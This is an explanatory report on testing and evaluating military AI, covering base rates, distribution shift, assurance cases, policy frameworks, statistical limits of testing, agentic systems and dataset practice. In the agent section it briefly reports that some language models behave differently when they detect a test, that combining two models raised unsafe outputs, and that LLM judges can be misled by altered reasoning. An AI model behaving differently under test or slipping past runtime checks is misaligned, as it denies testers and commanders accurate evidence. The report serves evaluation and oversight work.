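# Testing military AI with human operators and after fielding: how far it can justify trust

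## What trust in a military AI system is meant to rest on

Test and evaluation means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging those data against stated criteria. Armed forces have relied on it for decades to decide whether a missile, a radio or an aircraft is fit to issue to troops. They now also buy software that has learned its behaviour from examples, and they tell commanders and operators to trust this software only as far as the evidence warrants.

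An analyst in a headquarters reviews pictures from drones and satellites. An image classifier has already drawn a box round each vehicle and labelled it as a truck, a tank or a missile launcher, with a score between 0 and 1. She decides which boxes to pass on to the people who choose targets. The developers trained the classifier on many thousands of pictures in which people had marked the vehicles, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until its labels mostly agreed with the human ones. With this method, called supervised learning, they wrote no rule for what a launcher looks like.

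Suppose the classifier finds 90% of launchers (its recall) and wrongly labels 1% of other vehicles as launchers. In a test on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, it produces 455 launcher labels, of which 450 are correct, so its precision (the share of its launcher labels that are correct) is about 99%. If the drone then flies over a region where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, 100,000 vehicles will include 100 launchers. With the same software, the classifier will find 90 of them and mislabel 999 other vehicles, so its precision will fall to about 8%.

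Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. A changed mix of vehicles is a mild form. Snow, smoke, decoys or a new camera could be worse, because they could also change the 90% and 1% figures. Drift is a shift, or a loss of performance, that develops over time after fielding. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which testers have shown that a system works and for which the responsible officials have approved it. If the analyst is used to labels that are nearly always right, she may pass on the wrong ones too. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Her trust is calibrated when it matches the classifier's actual reliability in the situation at hand.

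### Why the older way of testing fits learned software badly

Traditional weapons testing assumes a fixed design. A military service writes the requirements, a manufacturer builds the weapon, and testers check the finished weapon against the requirements. Federal News Network's *Study finds major shortcomings in Air Force processes to test AI technologies* (2023), which reports on a National Academies study, describes how the Air Force tests physical weapons at set points before they enter service and hands a bomber to operational units once it has passed. This is reasonable for a bomber because its engineers understand why it flies, so they can test it at a limited number of speeds and altitudes and infer how it will perform at those in between. Next year's aircraft will also be much the same as the one tested.

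That argument is much harder to make for the classifier, because its logic comes from patterns in the training data rather than from code that someone wrote. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Pentagon's rules for the operational testing of AI, is built on this difference. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same distinction and treats older AI, in which programmers spell out the rules, as ordinary software that ordinary software tests can handle. A learned vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning that a tester could inspect.

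The outputs are also probabilistic. Two nearly identical pictures may get different labels, and training twice on the same inputs may produce two different models. Testers therefore cannot give a yes-or-no answer on whether the classifier meets a requirement such as "shall identify launchers". They can only report how often it was right in the conditions they sampled, with a margin of error. The Department of Defense guidebook lists unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, the number of parameters and dependence on the training data among the difficulties. It concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that test teams cannot readily generalise from the tests they do run.

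Retraining is the natural way to correct drift, but each retraining produces a model that the last test report does not cover. May Casterline, a data scientist at Nvidia who co-chaired the National Academies committee, told Federal News Network that AI needs constant retraining on what it encounters in the field, while the Air Force's test process moves through a series of milestones that take a long time to reach.

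Some of this is a matter of degree, since conventional weapons also carry software that gets updated. Late testing is also a problem beyond AI, though learned software makes it more serious. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon's policies for its main acquisition routes largely lacked the early, repeated testing that leading companies practise.

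### Four sources of trust

If one final test cannot justify trust in a system, several kinds of evidence are needed. The first is records of the training data. Records of where the pictures came from, who labelled them and which seasons and sensors they cover are evidence that the classifier had the chance to learn the right thing. Testers then check how well the model generalises by using an independent test dataset, which they withhold from the developer. The manual has detailed rules for such datasets. Good results are evidence that the model correctly labels pictures like those in the test, but the test does not involve the analyst.

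In human-in-the-loop testing, real or representative operators work with the system so that testers can measure how the two perform together. This differs from "keeping a human in the loop" of a combat decision, which concerns who authorises the use of force. A weapon can have a human in that loop without anyone having tested the two together. For an analyst using an AI classifier, human-in-the-loop tests should establish that she does her job better with the classifier than without it, and that she catches its mistakes. An accurate classifier does not guarantee either. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies for an evaluation system. The unit wants to compare people alone, AI alone and the two as a team, including under stress and with degraded networks (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*).

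Both results become less reliable over time. Continuous evaluation means measuring a system repeatedly through development and service, with rules for when testers must retest it or commanders must withdraw it. It should show that earlier findings still hold for the current model, enemy and weather. The manual requires programmes to specify in advance what will trigger new testing after fielding.

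Explanations are supposed to help people judge a system's outputs in cases that no test covered. For example, a display might shade the parts of a picture that most influenced the label, so the analyst could see whether the classifier had responded to the launcher or to the road it was parked on. This helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually produced the output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may raise the analyst's trust without making the label more reliable.

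### The assurance case, and two meanings of trust

An assurance case joins these pieces into a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the evidence to the claims. For the classifier, the top claim might be that analysts in this command find more launchers in an hour with version 4 of the model than without it, and pass on no more false ones. The claim would cover only daylight pictures from one type of drone over one region. Narrower claims support it. A dataset test supports the claim that version 4 finds nine launchers in ten, and a trial with analysts supports the claim that they reject most of the false boxes. Measurements from March support the claim that both remain true in March. If the case also claims that the model responds to the vehicle and not to its surroundings, faithful explanations could be part of the evidence.

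Any weakness is usually in the argument, because it depends on statements such as "the test pictures resemble what the drone will see", which no score on the test pictures can establish. Setting out the structure also shows which claims would lose their support if something changed. For example, a new camera invalidates the dataset test and every claim that depended on its result.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends assurance cases. But the guidebook covers machines that act physically, and it expressly excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as the analyst's classifier. Manual 5000.101 does cover this kind of software. It does not mention assurance cases, although it directs test organisations to seek access to contractors' documents on safety and mission assurance.

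A good assurance case produces justified confidence, meaning belief that a system will perform adequately in its intended use, held only as strongly as the evidence supports. Because this confidence depends on the evidence, two officers who read the same file should reach roughly the same level of it. An analyst's trust comes from other sources, such as her training, the look of the display and the last fifty boxes on her screen. She may rely on a poor classifier because it has not yet made an obvious mistake, or ignore a good one after a single absurd error. The second problem also matters, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, warns that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

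The Pentagon does not always distinguish trust from calibrated trust. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but a unit could be confident in a system without good reason. The same list includes the user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which is much closer to calibrated trust.

### Who tests, and who decides, in the United States

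An American programme gathers its evidence in stages that increasingly overlap. Developmental testing establishes whether the system meets its design requirements. For the classifier, this would mean testing it on datasets, running it on the computers it will use in the field, and trying to fool it. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, must ensure that this testing happens, and the contractor and government test teams carry it out. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees it, approving the developmental test strategies of certain major programmes and supplying an independent analysis of the test data for others.

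Operational testing uses representative users under realistic conditions to establish whether the system can do its mission. The service or other Pentagon body concerned designates a test agency to carry it out. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) sits above these agencies and independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work. It must also approve any exception to the manual's procedures for programmes on its oversight list.

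The milestone decision authority, rather than either set of testers, decides whether to field the system. This official determines whether a programme moves to its next stage, weighing the test results along with cost and urgency. For some programmes, the official is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) issues guidance on how to test AI and works with the testing offices on common tools. It recently moved under Research and Engineering, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The same under secretary is therefore now responsible for both the AI guidance and the oversight of developmental testing. The operational test office is the main check outside that under secretary's authority.

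These bodies issue documents that differ in how binding they are. Manual 5000.101 binds the services and agencies, while the 2025 guidebooks are advice. The Pentagon's six 2021 tenets of responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring, are less binding than the manual but carry more weight than the guidebooks. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of how programmes follow the tenets, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

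### Manual 5000.101 and what it leaves out

The operational test office issued the manual on 9 December 2024, together with its parent, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), which sets policy for operational and live-fire testing of all kinds of systems. (Live-fire testing examines whether a system survives attack and does the damage it should.) The 25-page manual assigns responsibilities and requires testers, over a system's life, to examine the datasets, the model, and the model as part of a larger system with human users. It then covers the testing process from planning to the final report. Programmes must supply "model cards", brief statements of what a model can do, where it fails and how it scored. The manual also sets criteria for human-machine teams and duties to detect drift.

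The manual focuses on supervised learning, which the operational test office regards as the most mature area for such procedures. It "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", and the office promises an update when methods for testing them mature. The office probably set this limit because supervised learning is easier to test. Each test picture has a known right answer, so testers can count errors. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to make a sequence of choices towards a goal, often with no single correct choice at each step. A generative model, which writes text or produces images, can give many acceptable answers to one request and many subtly wrong ones. The exclusion is not complete, since the manual also requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", a failure of generated content.

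Generative systems must still undergo operational testing under the parent instruction, but because the manual excludes them, testers have no AI-specific procedures in it to follow. The February 2025 guidebook does not provide such procedures either. The Department of Defense left the testing of generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions.

The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, combines intelligence feeds and helps staffs find, rank and process targets. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The manual would cover a supervised classifier that drew boxes around vehicles for such a platform, but not a language model that helped to rank the resulting targets.

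The Pentagon had not revised or withdrawn the manual as of July 2026. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, showed it on 11 July with its original date and no recorded change. Later that month, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, from the operational test office (DOT&E), still included it in the office's policy set. Related rules are changing, however. The department told the GAO in March 2026 that it planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, but did not specify this manual. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a September 2026 software instruction connects operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that programmes use to deliver new code. A new Barrier Removal Board can also waive testing requirements that do not come from statute. The manual is department policy, so it seems the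 board could waive its procedures, but it cannot waive the laws behind the operational test office.

### The British and Indian counterparts

Britain and India issued their own frameworks within the same eight weeks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive on the ministry's development and use of AI in general, whereas the American manual covers only operational and live-fire testing. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, summarizes the directive's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also requires staff who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced, according to *Principles into Practice*, a discussion aid developed with the ministry's research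 laboratory. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in mid-2025, according to the companion page *Supporting Resources*. This makes it harder for outsiders to see how project teams apply the principles.

General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of the defence research organisation, launched India's framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, on 17 October 2024 (The Week, *Defence ops to get smarter*, 2024). The law firm JSA gives the framework's five pillars as reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. It counts weak coordination and a lack of legal enforceability among the obstacles to putting India's policies on military AI into practice. Gowri (2025) describes a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency that guide and support adoption across the services. The United States,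 Britain and India all ask for reliability and for some way of understanding the machine, for which the American term is "traceable". The American principles also include "governable", which covers the ability to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves. Neither the British nor the Indian list has a heading of that name.

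## What a limited number of tests can prove

Testers usually express reliability as a failure rate, the share of attempts on which a system gets its task wrong. Tests can only rule out rates above some limit. How low that limit is depends mainly on the number of trials, and no number of trials can bring it to zero.

### What a flawless run rules out

Suppose a system fails any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the odds on the next. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 30%, a run of 20 successes would happen less than once in a thousand attempts, so a tester who sees such a run can dismiss a failure rate that high. She cannot dismiss a failure rate of 5%, because a system that fails that often would still pass all 20 trials about 36% of the time.

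By convention, testers dismiss every value of p that would produce the flawless run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n of its tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n once n is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After 20 clean trials the limit is 13.9%, so a commander still cannot rule out that the system fails in one use out of eight. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

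These numbers are minimums because they allow no failures. If the system fails once, the 1% claim needs 473 trials. Requiring zero failures can also reject systems that meet the requirement. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the requirement allows, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have a fair chance of passing, a programme must either build a system much better than the requirement or pay for a longer test that tolerates some failures.

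How hard it is to run 299 trials depends on what counts as a trial. For the image classifier, a trial is one labelled picture, and a computer can score thousands quickly. If the claim is about an analyst working with the classifier, a trial is one task she completes, and 299 tasks take many analysts or many days. In a live exercise, each trial also needs aircraft, crews and a range.

A large number of test pictures can also mislead. Suppose that 3,000 pictures come from ten flights. If the light and camera angle on each flight make the classifier succeed or fail on nearly all of that flight's pictures together, the test is closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000, and the limit is nearer 26% than 0.1%. Retraining the classifier also restarts the count of trials.

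### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before machine learning became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing a single copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

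The two NASA researchers then examined possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd.

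Redundancy looks more promising, but the case for it assumes that different versions of a program fail independently. Separate teams write three versions, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed on the same input far more often than independence predicts. Several classifiers trained on the same pictures could likewise all miss the same camouflaged launcher.

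Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and showed that testing brings diminishing returns even at much lower levels of reliability. Their example is a command-and-control system that was fixed after each failure in testing. After 40 failures, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long.

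Few uses of AI by a military headquarters require a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple, conservative designs that best protect against a system's own faults may be less effective against the enemy. For a classifier that supports an analyst, a failure rate of 1% might be acceptable, and testers with a good set of pictures can check whether the classifier meets that limit.

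There is no fixed ceiling for all software either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that even sympathetic readers had attributed such a ceiling to them. They argue that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Cheap computing now allows vast numbers of simulated trials, but it then matters more whether the simulation is sound and whether testers can judge each output correctly. If 1% of the labels on test pictures are wrong, a measured failure rate of 0.1% means very little. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

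### What earlier evidence can add

The formula above uses only the trial results. Bayesian statisticians object that testers usually know something about a system before the first trial. They therefore express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it as results arrive. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below 1%, which is probably the kind of answer a commander wants. The classical 95%, by contrast, means that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would rarely pass the test.

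For one convenient family of priors, the earlier evidence counts as b failure-free trials, so it is easy to calculate how many new trials it saves. After n new failure-free trials, the probability that the failure rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(b + n). If records of previous versions and developmental tests together count as 200 failure-free trials, then 99 new ones are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

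The result then depends on whether the earlier evidence really is worth 200 trials. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian method but are sceptical about how much testing it can save. By their calculation, an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To conclude after the same test that the system will probably run for a million hours without failure, the observer must have roughly believed that beforehand.

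A developer's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If someone starts with no opinion of a development method and sees it succeed on ten products out of ten, they should put its chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of similarity between software products. More recently, Strigini (2025) observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

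The Bayesian reply therefore seems most useful for supporting a moderate claim about a small change to a well-tested system. It is much less useful when a classifier is first deployed in a new region with a new camera, because it is unclear how many of the old trials should count.

### When the test mix differs from use

Both approaches assume that testers sample situations in the proportions that the system will meet in service. Reliability engineers call these proportions the operational profile. A failure rate describes a system under a particular profile, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that testers cannot use results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

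A model that correctly identifies 95% of exposed targets and 60% of camouflaged ones will score 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% on a test set that is 90% exposed and 10% camouflaged. If the enemy hides what it can in combat and the mix becomes 40% exposed and 60% camouflaged, the score falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. The error rate roughly triples, from 8.5% to 26%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of target is unchanged. A bigger test with the original mix would only have measured the 91.5% more precisely.

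Testers can do much to address this by reporting the two accuracies separately, so that a command can apply its own mix. But the rarer condition needs enough trials. In a test of 1,000 pictures with the 90/10 mix, only 100 show camouflaged targets, so the 60% accuracy on those has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The accuracy estimate for the combat mix has a margin of about six points, compared with less than two for the test mix. Testers who expect camouflage can instead use 500 pictures of each kind and weight the results afterwards, which reduces the combat margin to under three points.

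Reweighting test results cannot account for a condition that the test left out. If nobody photographed targets under smoke, there is no accuracy figure for smoke to weight. Testers must also partly guess the mix of conditions in a war that has not begun, so they need to know which conditions they have sampled as well as the average score.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Littlewood and Strigini observed that software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Combinatorial testing spreads a small number of tests over many such combinations.

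Testers first list the conditions that might matter and the values that each can take. With two kinds of terrain, two kinds of weather, two sensors, and jamming either off or on, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations. Next they list the pairs of values. There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice has four pairs of values, which makes 24 pairs. A single test covers six of them at once. Software then searches for a small set of tests that together include all 24. Here, five are enough:

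| Test | Terrain | Weather | Sensor | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Clear | Daylight camera | Off |
| 2 | Open | Snow | Infrared | On |
| 3 | Forest | Clear | Infrared | On |
| 4 | Forest | Snow | Daylight camera | On |
| 5 | Forest | Snow | Infrared | Off |

Covering every pair of values takes fewer tests than covering every combination, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values from any two conditions.

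If a fault always occurs when two particular values coincide, at least one of these tests will trigger it, but the tests can miss a fault that requires three. Suppose that the classifier fails when sunlight reflects off snow on open ground into a daylight camera. Test 2 has open ground with snow, test 4 has snow with the daylight camera, and test 1 has open ground with the daylight camera. No test has all three, so the system would pass every test and then fail when it met those conditions in use. The five tests include only 20 of the 32 possible three-way combinations. Eight well-chosen tests would include all 32, but would still leave half of the 16 full combinations untried.

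Learned software weakens even the guarantee for pairs, because it may fail on some pictures but not on others taken in the same conditions. If open snow causes errors in 30% of pictures, a single picture in test 2 will miss the problem 70% of the time. Each row therefore needs its own batch of pictures. Showing a 1% limit for each of the five rows takes 5 × 299 = 1,495 pictures, all without errors. The combined score is still not the failure rate in use, because the rows are not tested in the proportions given by the operational profile. The table also leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

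The same approach can reveal gaps in a dataset by checking which pairs of conditions its pictures contain. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), an Acquisition Innovation Research Center report sponsored by the Pentagon's operational test office, includes work on a data-coverage tool called CODEX.

### An enemy who searches for weaknesses

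Random sampling works well for weather, which does not depend on what would confuse the classifier, but not for an enemy's choices, which do. Suppose that a classifier has passed 2,995 trials without a failure and that its true failure rate is just under 0.1%, with every failure caused by one unusual pattern of netting that about one vehicle in a thousand currently carries. The test result is correct for the current mix of vehicles. But if the enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every launcher, the classifier will miss every launcher.

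The enemy's search may also take much less effort than the test. If one pattern in a thousand works, someone trying patterns at random on a copy of the model will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one, and can then use that pattern indefinitely. More random trials lower the limit on the average failure rate, but they do not show that no such pattern exists.

Testers can respond with red-teaming, in which skilled people look for ways to make the system fail. If they find none, the report should describe the effort they made rather than give a failure rate. For example, if four specialists with a copy of the model spent two weeks without finding a reliable way to hide a launcher, this is useful evidence about how much effort an attack would take. It is reassuring only if the enemy is no more skilled or patient than the specialists.

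### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that is given a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. It uses software tools and often keeps a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

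In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods could support promises of this kind. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, focusing on the United States, Britain and NATO, and identified the assumptions about the system under test that underlie each method. They found eight, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

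| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent composes new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms are known before deployment | New tools and subagents can join later |
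| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early variation affects every later step, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Accumulated memory changes behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of components are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another text that did not exist at design time |
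| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Opacity, speed and delegation make both harder |

Sampling depends on the first assumption. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where units should go. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another removes the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional testing method could classify both as "unit reassignment" and test only one, although the second might be disastrous.

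The 3/n limit depends on the trials being independent. A tester could make them independent by wiping the agent's memory before each run, but she would then be testing a fresh agent, while the staff would be using one with weeks of accumulated memory. If she left the memory in place, each run could affect the next, and 299 runs might provide much less evidence than 299 independent trials. Some language models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even realistic tasks may mislead testers about how the models behave in service.

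Some experimental evidence supports the concern about components. Richard and colleagues cite work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. The experiment used a deliberately hostile combination rather than a military system, so these percentages do not apply to military systems. Testers can vary how agents are connected and use combinatorial designs to limit the number of tests, but these designs rely on failures coming from a few interacting conditions, and nobody has validated that premise for agents.

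The review, though, mostly infers these problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. It did not test any military agent. It relied on public documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews, and acknowledges that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems. The argument about memory and independence is strong without further experiments because it follows from how such agents work, but how much the problem matters in practice is still unknown.

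### The narrower claims that survive

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably across command and control. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature, such as a claim that the agent is acceptable for a stated role in stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already define such limits by road type, speed and weather. Limits for a military agent are harder to define because the enemy will try to push the agent outside them.

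Testers might also claim to recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable. To do this they must examine the whole trajectory, the recorded sequence of steps and tool calls. People cannot read thousands of these, so developers use other language models as judges. In one study that the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

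A third claim concerns rules that software enforces while the agent runs. For example, a checker could block any strike request that lacks an officer's authorisation. This claim relies much less on sampling, because the checker can block the request whatever steps led to it. Testers still have to establish that the checker works and that the agent cannot bypass it. The approach suits only rules that someone can write precisely, which excludes most judgements about whether a plan is good.

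The remaining claim is that variation between runs stays within a measured range. Testers repeat the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the trajectories differ. The results give later monitoring a baseline. Richard and colleagues would attach expiry conditions to this evidence. If testers restore the starting memory each time, 299 runs without a failure can again support a 1% limit on the failure rate, but only for that task and starting memory.

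## Evidence from data: training sets and held-out tests

The easiest evidence to get about an image classifier is its score on pictures that people have already labelled. A computer can produce this score in minutes and repeat the test after every retraining. But the score means little unless testers know where the pictures came from, whether the labels are correct, and whether the developers have already used them to improve the model.

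### Four datasets and who holds them

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI divides a programme's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teaching the model | The same data |
| Validation | Developers | Checking progress and adjusting settings | From the same population |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | May be from the same population |
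| Independent test | Testers only | Judging operational performance | No examples in common, and some unfamiliar conditions |

Developers use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as how much the model changes after each mistake. They try several values and keep the one that gives the best result. After training, developers and government testers both run the model on the test set, so that they evaluate it in the same way.

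A score becomes less trustworthy once developers can see the test pictures, even if nobody cheats. Suppose they train 20 versions of the classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and compare them on 400 test pictures. If the versions make unrelated errors, chance will typically move each score about two points up or down, and the best of the 20 will score about 84%. The developers will keep that version and report its score, which is about four points too high. On pictures not used to choose it, the same version should score about 80%.

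The operational test agency therefore withholds the independent test set, with help from a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager appoints. But if testers tell the developers which withheld pictures the model got wrong, and the developers retrain it on those errors, its next score on the same pictures will also be too high. According to the manual, the independent set will grow over time, which helps if the added pictures are new.

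It also says that the independent set must share no instances with the other three. This rule is too weak for drone video, because two frames from the same second are separate instances but almost the same picture. Testers will get a fairer result if they withhold whole flights.

The independent set must also include out-of-distribution samples, which are examples unlike the training data. New pictures similar to the training data can show that the model has learned a general pattern rather than memorised individual pictures. But the pattern may be how a launcher looks in pictures from one camera, and more pictures from that camera would not reveal this. Testers should report results for familiar and unfamiliar pictures separately, because a combined score depends on the proportion of each, as the earlier calculation with camouflaged targets showed.

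The manual suggests judging a test set by how much it differs from the training data and by how closely it matches the operational environment. A set can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, pictures of launchers in a tropical port might differ greatly from the training data and still be almost useless to a command in the Arctic.

### The Air Force's confidently wrong classifier

An Air Force experiment shows how far performance can fall when the pictures change. The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) had picked up by 13 December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that an experimental target recognition program performed well in perfect conditions, using data from a sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface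 missile at a slanting angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence was 90%.

The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. A classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. An analyst can then save time by checking only the low-scoring labels. That would have been dangerous in this experiment, because the scores stayed high while most of the labels were wrong. Testers can check calibration by grouping labels by score and counting how many in each group are correct, but they need to repeat the check on unfamiliar pictures.

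The experiment is weaker evidence about how often such failures happen. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change caused the fall in accuracy. Simpson gave a rough figure in a talk, and Defense One did not report how many pictures it was based on. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original account describes a test of an experimental program. The test is best read as a clear example from 2021 of a failure that testers should look for, not as an estimate of how well current systems perform.

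### Data cards, model cards and labels

Simpson blamed the training data, and good records might have revealed the problem before the test. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and annotated it, and what it is for. A card for this program could have shown that the training pictures came from one kind of sensor at one angle. The model card would then have had no results for overhead pictures. Someone comparing the two cards with the planned use could have seen that there was no evidence the program would work for that use.

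The manual requires both cards in a programme's test strategy. It also calls for the history of the training data, version records for data and models, and a statement of which test data are real and which are synthetic. These records let testers trace a strange result to a particular batch of images, but they do not prove that the labels in that batch are correct.

Labelling was a persistent problem for Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video and which later produced the Maven Smart System. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that the team first used volunteers from the military services. The volunteers labelled inconsistently, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with mixed success. Manson said the problems continue,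 although the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Small labelling errors matter most when targets are rare. A test set of 10,000 vehicles might contain 100 launchers. If the labellers mark all 100 correctly but also label 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles as launchers, 99 of the 199 launcher labels will be wrong. A perfect classifier would find all 100 real launchers but score only about 50% on recall, because the test would count the 99 mislabelled vehicles as misses. A worse classifier that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher.

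One way to check labels is to have two people label a sample independently and to report in the data card how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove the labels are correct, because both people may mistake the same decoy for a launcher. Labels on pictures from exercises can be checked against the organisers' knowledge of where they parked each vehicle.

### Precision, recall and base rates

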